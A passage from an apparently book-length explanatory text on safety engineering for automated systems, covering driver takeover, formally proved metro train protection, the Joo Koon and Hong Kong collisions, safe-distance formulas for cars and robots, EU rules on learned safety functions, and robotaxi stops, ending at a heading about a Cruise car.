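Designers can reply that Uber's form of human supervision was poor. Its operator received no useful warning and had no colleague beside her, and supervisors rarely watched the camera recordings. There is good evidence that some of these conditions can be improved. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning or no warning, and faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that these measures "begin" to address the problem, but it did not measure how many missed hazards they prevent.

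Monitoring a driver's eyes also has a limit, because a driver can look at an obstacle and still hit it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limitations. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

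The result comes from a single staged failure and does not give a crash rate for ordinary roads. It does show that drivers can look at the road without being ready to act, and a camera can easily check only whether they are looking. Written instructions seem to have a similar limit, since the Ethiopian 737 MAX crew apparently found the right switches and still lost the aircraft. Repeated practice in a simulator should prepare pilots better than a bulletin, but no published accident record is large enough to show by how much.

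The evidence therefore supports using training, alerts and monitoring to make a good response more likely, but not a safety analysis that assumes everyone responds in three seconds. If Boeing had let its simulated pilots take eight seconds, with the stick shaker running and the instruments disagreeing, it would have tested conditions much closer to those the Lion Air crews faced.

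## Driverless trains and software proved correct

Paris Metro Line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, so its designers could not count on a person to brake if the automation failed. They relied on automatic train protection, a safety protocol that brakes a train before it can exceed a safe speed or pass a point where it must stop. RATP, the operator, wanted mathematical proof that the protection software met its specification.

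### Automatic train protection

A metro train travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop, which is often farther than anyone can see in a tunnel. Railways therefore use signalling to keep trains apart. Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and allows one train into each. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), describes the newer method, communications-based train control (CBTC). Each train reports its position and speed by radio to a trackside computer, the zone controller, which calculates how far every train may go. The protected space moves with the train, so trains can run closer together.

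A train usually measures its position by counting wheel turns, and corrects the count when it passes a beacon on the track. Because wheels slip, the result is a range of possible positions, and the protection software has to assume the least favourable one.

*25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes how the zone controller and the on-board computer divide the work. The zone controller combines the train positions with the state of the signals and sends each train a limit of movement authority, the point it must not pass. The on-board computer then calculates a protection curve, which gives the highest speed at each place from which the train can still stop before the limit. Other software drives the train along a lower curve. If the train exceeds the protection curve, the emergency brake comes on. This is run-time assurance, with the driving software as the primary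 controller.

The curve comes from the stopping-distance formula used for the car driving at a wall, plus an allowance for reaction time. At 20 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s² and a two-second delay, the train must begin braking 240 metres before the limit. On a 3% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking to about 0.7 m/s², and the distance grows to about 326 metres. The software therefore needs a correct map of the slopes as well as a correct formula.

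If the radio fails, the train gets no new limit and has to stop before the last one it received. The zone controller has to keep other trains out of the space around it. Emergency brakes usually need power to stay released, so a power failure applies them. Designers can have a train brake when almost any information is missing, because a stationary train is normally safe, unlike an aircraft or a patient whose insulin pump has stopped.

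### From a safety rule to code

RATP became interested in proof through SACEM, a computerized speed-control system for the RER A line whose development began in 1977. Bonvoisin recounts that concern arose about the system's more than 60,000 lines of software before it entered service. With help from the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, RATP had the finished code described in a mathematical notation, which uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios. Engineers corrected them before the system opened in 1989.

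In Abrial's B method, engineers first write a mathematical model, then turn it into code in steps and prove each step correct. The model, called an abstract machine, has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a statement that must always be true. The tool Atelier B generates proof obligations, the individual statements that engineers have to prove. According to *Teaching and Training Formalization* (2023), they include statements that the invariant is consistent, that it holds at the start, and that every operation preserves it.

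A simplified machine for the rule "no two trains in one block" looks like this:

```
variable    position(t), the block that train t is in
invariant   if t and u are different trains, position(t) ≠ position(u)
move(t, b)  if no train is in b, then position(t) := b
```

If every train starts in its own block, the invariant holds at the start. To show that "move" preserves it, suppose that it holds before train t moves into block b. The other trains stay where they were, so they are still in different blocks from one another. None of them is in b, because "move" requires b to be empty, so t does not share a block with any of them. This argument covers any number of trains and any sequence of moves, whereas tests can only check a sample of these cases.

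If the engineer had left out "if no train is in b", the tool would still have required a proof that u is not in b. The proof would have failed because there was nothing to base it on, and that failure would have pointed the engineer to the missing condition.

The next step, refinement, replaces the mathematics with something a computer can run quickly. Here it adds an array that records whether each block is occupied:

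```
link        occupied[b] is true exactly when some train is in b
move(t, b)  if occupied[b] is false, then
                occupied[position[t]] := false
                occupied[b] := true
                position[t] := b
```

The new proof obligations require that the refined operation do only what the abstract one allows and that it preserve the link between the array and the trains. If a programmer forgot the line that marks b as occupied, the next train could enter b too, but the proof of the link would fail first. The last refinement is written in B0, a restricted form of B without sets or quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). A translator can turn it into a language such as Ada or C.

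A proof that an algorithm meets its specification is worth more when the two differ. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues explain in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that engineers keep the specification abstract so that they don't just prove that a copy matches its original.

The example also treats a train as a point. A real train occupies two blocks while it crosses from one to the next, and the software may release the first only when the last car has left it. A more realistic model therefore needs the length of every train. It also needs other rules. For example, the metro model in *Lessons Learned/Sharing the Experience of Developing a Metro System Case Study* (2012) includes the rule that a moving train has its doors closed.

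### The size of the proofs and the service record

Lecomte and colleagues report that the Line 14 software had more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Bonvoisin reports 150,000 lines of Ada, perhaps because he counts more of the system.

Lecomte and colleagues report that a typical on-board protection program had 23,000 proof obligations, 83% of which the tool proved automatically. Engineers had to prove the remaining 3,900 or so by guiding the tool. To help it, they added 3,000 mathematical rules, about 450 of which needed a proof written by a person and checked by a third party. An incorrect rule could let the tool "prove" something false, so human error is still possible at this step. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) mentions a larger program, a train controller with 300,000 lines of Ada and 160,000 proof obligations.

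Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug in the Line 14 software after its proof was complete, whether during validation, integration, on-site testing or service. They work for ClearSy, which makes Atelier B, so they have an interest in this record. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software continues to keep the line safe, and quotes an RATP official who in 1998 called it "almost perfect the first time", a slightly weaker claim than that it had no bugs.

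Even a record with no dangerous failures is limited evidence of safety. If 20 trains ran 20 hours a day for 25 years without one, they would accumulate about 3.7 million hours, and the rule of three would put the rate of dangerous failures below about one in 1.2 million hours. That bound is far weaker than the limit of one in a billion hours required for catastrophic failures in aviation. The absence of bugs during testing is more impressive, because testers were looking for them and software of this size usually has many.

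Other railways have adopted the method. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, reports that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom control system whose code comes from B, and that Siemens has adapted the Line 14 product for many others. B is much rarer outside the railways. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or customer demands them, or when the methods make some task about ten times faster.

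### What the proof leaves out

The proof extends only as far as B0, and the translator, compiler and processor that come after it can each introduce errors. Lecomte and colleagues therefore state that software cannot reach the highest railway integrity level by itself, even if engineers develop it with B. Line 14 uses a processor that attaches check codes to its data to expose calculation errors. A newer ClearSy platform translates each model in two different ways, runs both versions on each of two microcontrollers and compares the four results.

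The software also depends on data about the track, such as slopes and the positions of signals. Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel note in *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) that Line 14 kept its data and software in one B project, but that proving properties of large data sets this way can become very difficult. Railways now often check the data separately. People used to take more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, but a program does it in minutes once someone has formalized the rules. The program can detect a signal that is missing from a list, but it detects a wrongly measured slope only if the error breaks a rule.

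The hardest assumption to check is that the computer's record matches the railway. The invariant in the example concerns the numbers stored in "position", so if a stored position is wrong, two real trains can collide while the invariant remains true. Two accidents, in Singapore and Hong Kong, involved wrong or incomplete records. The official accounts do not mention a formal proof of either system, so the accidents do not refute one. In both cases, however, an assumption that such a proof would have needed was false.

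### The Joo Koon collision

On 15 November 2017 a train in automatic mode ran into a stationary train at Joo Koon station in Singapore, injuring 37 people. Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, traces the accident to complications from running two signalling systems on one line. A new CBTC system from Thales controlled trains at the western end. On the rest of the line an older fixed-block system controlled them, and the new one ran only in the background.

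Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision* reconstructs the sequence from press conferences:

1. As the first train left its depot, its two on-board CBTC computers probably lost contact with each other. The new system then recorded the train as three cars long instead of six.
2. The system has a second layer of protection for such faults, which treats the train as an obstruction and puts a protective zone around it.
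3. Near Clementi station, the train passed a trackside circuit that engineers had not yet adapted to the new system, and this removed the zone. The older system was still keeping other trains away, so nobody noticed.
4. When the new system took over at Pioneer station, the driver saw that something was wrong, reported it, and drove by hand at no more than 18 km/h to Joo Koon, where the passengers got off. The driver had to open the platform doors manually, which closed the platform track to other trains. A second train, with 517 passengers, stopped 36 metres behind.
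5. When the driver closed the platform doors, the system reopened the track. It had a record of only three of the six cars, so it treated the way as clear. The second train started automatically and hit the first at about 16 km/h.

The failed assumption was that a protective zone stays in place as long as the system doesn't know exactly where the train is. In terms of the example, the software marked a block as free although no train had left it. A proof that "move" is safe would not have caught this, because a different operation, passing a trackside circuit, changed the record. A model that included this operation would have produced an obligation that nobody could prove. But someone would have had to think of including it, and Thales had not anticipated this sequence of failures, according to Khaw (2018) in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*.

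The second train had a driver with an emergency stop button. By a rough calculation, the train took 10 to 16 seconds to cover the 36 metres, depending on how quickly it accelerated. Khaw says the driver could not brake in time, and that neither drivers nor control-centre staff knew that the protective zone could disappear. The motoring magazine Torque reports that the control centre let the train proceed in automatic mode, so the driver did not expect to have to brake.

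Afterwards the authorities separated the two parts of the line until the new system covered all of it. Thales modified the circuit, corrected the software and set up a simulator in Singapore.

### The Hong Kong test collision

The Hong Kong accident happened during a drill at 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, when the Tsuen Wan Line was closed to passengers. Its operator, MTR, was using 34 trains to practise what to do if the main control computers failed.

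According to EMSD, the new signalling system had three zone controllers. The first was in control, and the second held the same data so that it could take over at once. Bad data could therefore disable both. To guard against this, the third received only some of the first controller's data and had to rebuild the rest itself when it took over. The rebuilt data included the conflict zones, which are places, such as crossovers, where only one train may be at a time.

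After a software change in July 2017, the third controller failed to run the routine that rebuilt the conflict zones. When it took over during the drill, it had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station and let two trains enter. One, travelling at 19 km/h, hit the side of the other, which was travelling at 31 km/h. The driver of the first train had pressed the emergency stop button, but too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

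The failed assumption in this case was that a backup computer has all the data it needs when it takes control. B has a proof obligation for this, since the invariant must hold at the start. But the contractor's design documents did not mention that the third controller had to rebuild the conflict zones, and an engineer who based a model on those documents might have left out this step too.

*18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report* (Tang, 2019) reproduces the finding of MTR's investigation panel that nothing in the software stopped the third controller from taking over without conflict-zone protection. A simpler safeguard would have been for the controller to treat every crossover as occupied until it had rebuilt the data. This would have stopped trains unnecessarily but prevented the collision.

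EMSD later reproduced the collision by running the same software in a simulator. The contractor had not fully simulated this case before testing it on the track. MTR's independent safety assessor had warned in October 2018 that the system's flaws could lead to unsafe incidents, and in February and March 2019 that such incidents were unacceptably likely. MTR postponed the system's opening but continued the drills. The assessor's remit did not cover whether the system was ready for tests with trains. EMSD's consultants found that a PowerPoint presentation had been mistaken for permission to run the drills. One of EMSD's experts points out that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop testing.

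EMSD concluded that MTR should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found a similar weakness after a collision at a level crossing, where the track owner, Network Rail, had no clear understanding with the manufacturer of how the warning software met the required integrity level.

Train protection is supposed to brake when information is missing, but in both the Joo Koon and Hong Kong collisions, the system let a train move because it lacked information about a danger. In the week of the Hong Kong accident, Singapore's Land Transport Authority stated in *Causes for Joo Koon Station Hong Kong MTR Incidents Different* that the two collisions had completely different causes, which is true of the immediate faults but not of this shared failure.

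### Moving trains by hand

When the protection system stops a train, the control room first has to find out why. If the fault clears and the system again has a reliable position for the train, controllers can let it continue. Otherwise they usually check that the track ahead is clear and the points are locked, then allow a driver to move the train slowly by hand, which railways call degraded operation. On a driverless line, a member of staff may first have to reach the train.

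Low speed replaces some of the missing protection. At the 18 km/h limit in Singapore, a driver who reacts in two seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, and can usually see at least that far. However, this works only if the driver is looking ahead, and low speed does not protect against a wrongly set route or another train still running automatically, as at Joo Koon.

Leaving the train where it is also carries risks, because passengers stuck in a tunnel may fall ill, or force the doors and walk along the track. Controllers therefore have to arrange for staff to move the train by hand, a rare procedure, under time pressure and with less technical protection than usual. Suppose staff move one train in a thousand by hand, and each such movement is a thousand times as likely to end in a collision as an automatic one. Manual movements then account for about half of all collisions,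 and improving the automatic system can eliminate at most the other half.

Accident reports describe several ways this can go wrong. In June 2019 an empty train on the Tsuen Wan Line hit a buffer stop because its driver had not followed the procedures for controlling the train, according to EMSD's *C&W TTC Written Question No. 11/2019* (2019). EMSD's *Highlights of RB’s work* records that in October, when station closures forced the same line to run a special short service, a train carrying 315 passengers followed instructions to take a special track and hit the concrete buffer at the end of it. In Singapore in 2016, a train killed two trainees who were on their way to investigate a possible signalling fault. Their team had not followed the rules for entering the track while trains were running, according to LTA's *Financial Penalties Imposed on SMRT for Two Rail Incidents*.

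Bainbridge described how people lose skills they rarely use, and drills address that problem. MTR had good reason to rehearse a computer failure, but it used real trains, with software that had not been tested for that situation.

### Extending proof to the whole system

Writing a proof about the whole railway, including equipment and operating procedures, can expose a missing assumption. Lecomte and colleagues describe how engineers did this for the New York subway's Flushing line with Event-B, an extension of B to whole systems. They wrote models, each a page or two long, that set out why the system is safe and what each part must guarantee. At Joo Koon, such a model might have included the requirement that no trackside circuit may remove a protective zone. Bonvoisin describes a complete formal demonstration of safety as RATP's "Holy Grail".

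The evidence also has to be updated when the software changes, as Hong Kong's did in 2017. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. An engineer fills in a sentence template for each requirement, and the tools turn it into a formal statement and check it against a model of the robot's software. Some of the tools search the states that the model can reach, and another constructs proofs. The results go straight into the safety case. Yan and colleagues applied the method to a robot that removes screws, a mail-delivery robot, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a high-voltage controller. After a software change, the tools can repeat the checks automatically, but a person still has to write any new requirement, so the tools would not have supplied the one missing from the Hong Kong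 documents.

Other recent work addresses the step from specification to code. Copilot is a language for writing safety monitors, which NASA uses on experimental vehicles. Its compiler translates each monitor's specification into a C program. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program raises the same alarms as the specification for every possible input. They completed the tool in just under a year and found several compiler bugs, which the developers have fixed. In one, the function that gives a number's sign returned 1 for zero instead of 0. The tool does not check whether the specification itself is right.

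## Safe-distance formulas for cars and industrial robots

Train protection works because every train reports its position and the system reserves the track ahead of it. People near a car or a factory robot don't reserve space this way, so a safe stopping distance depends partly on an assumption about what they will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes that assumption in its formula for the gap between two cars, and speed and separation monitoring does the same for the gap between an industrial robot and a person.

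### The gap between two cars

RSS comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the limits of testing. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and showing that a driverless car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles. Simulation cannot fully replace those miles. A simulator may predict accidents correctly for one version of the software, but miss that the next version does something that confuses human drivers. They therefore propose a rule whose safety they can prove. The rear car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

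d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, assuming the worst case, in which it is still speeding up. The third term is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

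Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

The car covers that distance in two seconds, which is the gap many driving instructors recommend. Most of the distance comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. If both braked at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough.

RSS triggers when the gap falls below d. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

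### Why cars that obey the rule do not collide

The proof is by induction. Two cars cannot collide while the gap between them is safe, because the gap has to become unsafe first. At the moment it does, it equals d, which is by definition just enough for the rear car to stop behind the front car. So either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without hitting the front car. The argument then repeats from the next safe moment, for the whole journey.

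RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If two cars are driving side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. If one is following the other and gets too close, the rear car must brake.

A car in traffic must respond to several vehicles at once, so the required responses must not conflict. RSS prevents conflicts by making each response a limit on what the car may do and having the car obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change to the rules would allow conflicts. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

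They conclude that if all road users respond properly and stay within the assumed limits, there will be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the lengthwise rule for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. In the second case, both cars must brake, so the safe distance includes two stopping distances.

RSS gives a single car among human drivers a weaker guarantee that it will not cause an accident. On a wide motorway the car may have others on every side, and it cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They base RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable care towards others. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, and must be careful where it cannot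 see far. It must also avoid an accident that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

### Who chooses the numbers

The proof holds for any parameter values, but the real car is safe only if the values are realistic. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops 5 m sooner, and the rear car, braking at 4 m/s², hits it at about 6 m/s. A front car that crashes into a lorry stops faster than braking could stop it. To be safe even then, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 65.4 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they argue that regulators should set the parameter values.

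IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, addresses part of this task. According to the page of the IEEE group that wrote it, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard lists, for each of a set of traffic scenarios, the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must at least consider, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It does not require RSS, and an IEEE white paper shows how several models can use the assumptions. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find suitable values for them. A developer therefore has to address the front car's braking explicitly, but still has to justify the figure of 8 m/s².

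IEEE 2846 leaves out sensing errors, although the formula needs accurate speeds and positions. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s and the sensors measure 20 m/s, the calculated gap is almost 5 m too short. It is worse if the car does not track an object properly, as happened with the pedestrian in Tempe. Mobileye addresses sensing errors through redundancy, using at least two independent sensing systems able to detect every object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that developers could then validate the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. That figure depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy rain or low sun might degrade both.

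Other drivers can also make the gap shorter than the safe distance. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead of the RSS car. RSS holds the other driver responsible, but the gap is now 25 m too short. If the RSS car slows to 18 m/s, it needs only 29.4 m, and the gap takes about seven seconds to grow that large. If the other driver brakes hard during those seconds, the cars may collide even though the RSS car has not broken any rule. Drivers could cut in often in dense traffic, since a 40 m gap has room for several cars. Counting only the accidents an RSS car was responsible for would therefore understate the risk to its passengers.

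### The gap between a robot and a person

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition named speed and separation monitoring, but the details came in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. The 2025 edition includes most of that specification. It also drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, and an arm that is otherwise safe to work beside is still dangerous if it holds a knife.

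*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the separation formula:

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + margins

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the robot's stopping time, and S_s is its stopping distance. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

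Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the robot then stops in 0.3 s over 0.15 m, and the margins add up to 0.2 m:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of this, because the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped.

Stopping whenever someone came within 1.09 m would interrupt a lot of work. A slower robot needs less distance, so the controller can instead solve the formula for the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. With the same braking and margins, the example gives:

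| Distance to the person | Highest permitted robot speed |
|---|---|
| 1.09 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.36 m or less | 0 |

A factory may use a simpler method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot's speed falls linearly as a person approaches, from full speed at the edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. If the warning field began 1.09 m from the robot and the protective field 0.36 m from it, the robot would move at 0.47 m/s when the person was 0.70 m away, slightly below the permitted speed.

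The formula has to assume how a person will move, just as RSS has to assume how the front car will brake. The related standard ISO 13855 fixes a speed of 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. In the example, someone running at 3 m/s would need a distance of 1.65 m and could reach the robot before it stopped. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes only 0.8 m/s, on the grounds that its workspace is small. Using 1.6 m/s would add 18 cm to the distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes constant acceleration instead of the usual constant walking speed, and relies on the margin to cover jerkier movements.

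If people have to work closer than this, the standard offers power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit or squeeze. The 2025 edition lists limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, which traps it. It also requires the installer to measure the forces and pressures.

### Sensors, stop circuits and restarts

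A correct distance protects people only if the scanner works and the robot stops on command. Engineers grade such safety functions by performance level, an integrity level that runs from a to e. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218:2025 requires level d for most robots, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Level b, or less than one in 100,000 hours, is enough for an arm that weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s.

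The failure rate covers the whole chain from sensor to brakes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a conventional emergency stop from Siemens, the authors' employer. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety computer 5.0, and the switches that cut the power 1.5. The total is about 7.4, or one failure in roughly 136 million hours. The switches' rate is low partly because there are two of them and the system detects when one sticks.

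These rates only cover faults in the equipment. Even a perfectly reliable stop circuit will stop the robot too late if the stopping distance it uses is too short. The stopping distance depends on the speed, the load and how far the arm reaches, so manufacturers must measure it at 33%, 66% and 100% of each, unless the robot has a safety function that limits its stopping time or distance. The 2025 edition also requires checksums and other protection for safety settings, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

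Machines can stop in three ways. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes under power and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop brakes and leaves the power on. After a category 2 stop, a safety function called monitored standstill can check that the robot stays where it is.

A sensor reading automatically triggers a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Ding and colleagues stress that the emergency stop only supplements the other protection, so designers must not rely on someone reaching the button in time.

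After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. Someone has to reset it and then start it deliberately. A protective stop may need the same treatment, depending on the area the sensor covers. A scanner that covers the whole area can detect when the person has left, so the robot can safely resume by itself. A light curtain, which is a row of beams across an opening, detects a person only while they are crossing it. It can't detect someone who has already walked through, and an automatic restart could injure them. Every stop in the cell that Ding and colleagues built therefore requires a manual reset, which is safe only if the operator first checks that nobody is inside.

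### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Conventional machines are safe without power, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. Its safe state is standing upright, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

In one study, a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, carried small cubes between two workstations in a space of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety computer sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill. The sensors and the safety computer can meet the highest performance level. The balancing software takes the place of the two power switches in a conventional machine, but nobody has established how often it fails, and it runs on an ordinary computer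 that is not rated for safety.

A sudden stop can throw a walking robot off balance, so stopping harder does not always make it safer. If the robot has one foot in the air, it must first put that foot down in the right place. Measured stopping times ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and a designer has to use the longest.

Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. This seems to include the radio link's usual delay of up to 39 milliseconds. But the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which would bring the total to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

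In all 12 trials in which the team interrupted communication, the robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. Twelve successes are too few to rule out a fall in about one stop in five. Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system is certifiable. They mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before that becomes impossible. The monitor uses the same idea as a safe set but gives only a probability.

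Existing standards do not fill the gap. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, listed it as a working draft in June 2025 in *ISO/WD 25785-1*. ISO now lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still needs a wider vote before publication. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a separate part will cover installation.

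On 2 December, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on proposals to write mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including their mechanical and electrical safety, according to Zhou and Zhang's (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The consultation runs only until 9 December.

### Learned safety functions in European law

The laser scanner in a robot cell follows fixed rules, but a manufacturer might prefer a camera and a neural network that has learned to recognize people. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the manufacturer cannot certify a safety function alone if it has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess it. The machine must also stay within its defined task and range of movement while it learns. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes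 a network that never changes after it leaves the factory.

The stricter procedure applies when a learned component performs the safety function, so a designer can avoid it by using run-time assurance. In such a design, a neural network can plan the robot's movements while a conventional scanner and stop circuit perform the safety function of keeping the robot away from people.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure, and to remain aware of their own tendency to trust automation too much. The Article sets no general minimum for how much time they must have to react.

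These requirements do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

The Omnibus went further for machinery and moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's annex. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations, which include Article 14. Road vehicles were already in that section, so Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars either. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the European Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery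 rules through delegated acts and keep the level of protection equivalent. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on emergency stops, so a factory robot will still need one. The delegated acts will determine whether the people overseeing the robot must also be able to interpret what its AI is doing.

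## Driverless taxis that stop and ask for help

Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody at the wheel to take over. When it cannot continue, it stops and contacts a worker in a remote operations centre. The safe state it tries to reach is called its minimal risk condition. A robot arm can usually stay stopped in its cell without harming anyone, but a stopped car may block an ambulance or be just beyond a bend on a fast road.

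### Choosing where to stop

A driverless taxi may stop because of a fault, such as a failed sensor, or because its software cannot interpret a situation. It can either stop in its lane or pull over. Pulling over clears the road, but the car must be able to steer and detect whatever is beside it. If the sensors covering the next lane have failed, stopping in lane may be safer. Once it has stopped, the car sends a request to a remote worker, who can look through its cameras, advise it, or send someone to collect it.

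Stopping is "minimal risk" only compared with the car's other options, and the remaining risk depends on the road. Suppose the driver of a following car takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs 30 metres to stop from 12 m/s on a city street and 120 metres from 30 m/s on a freeway. If a bend on the freeway hides the stopped robotaxi until the driver is 100 metres away, the following car hits it at about 15 m/s (35 mph).

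Stops on city streets caused complaints early on. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial rides citywide. According to a California Assembly paper, the authority's letter cited unplanned stops that blocked lanes for minutes at a time and emergency calls about robotaxis obstructing traffic. Most of these stops never appear in crash statistics, so the state's new rules require companies to report immobilized vehicles as well as collisions. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* summarizes the rules.

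### The Cruise car that pulled over

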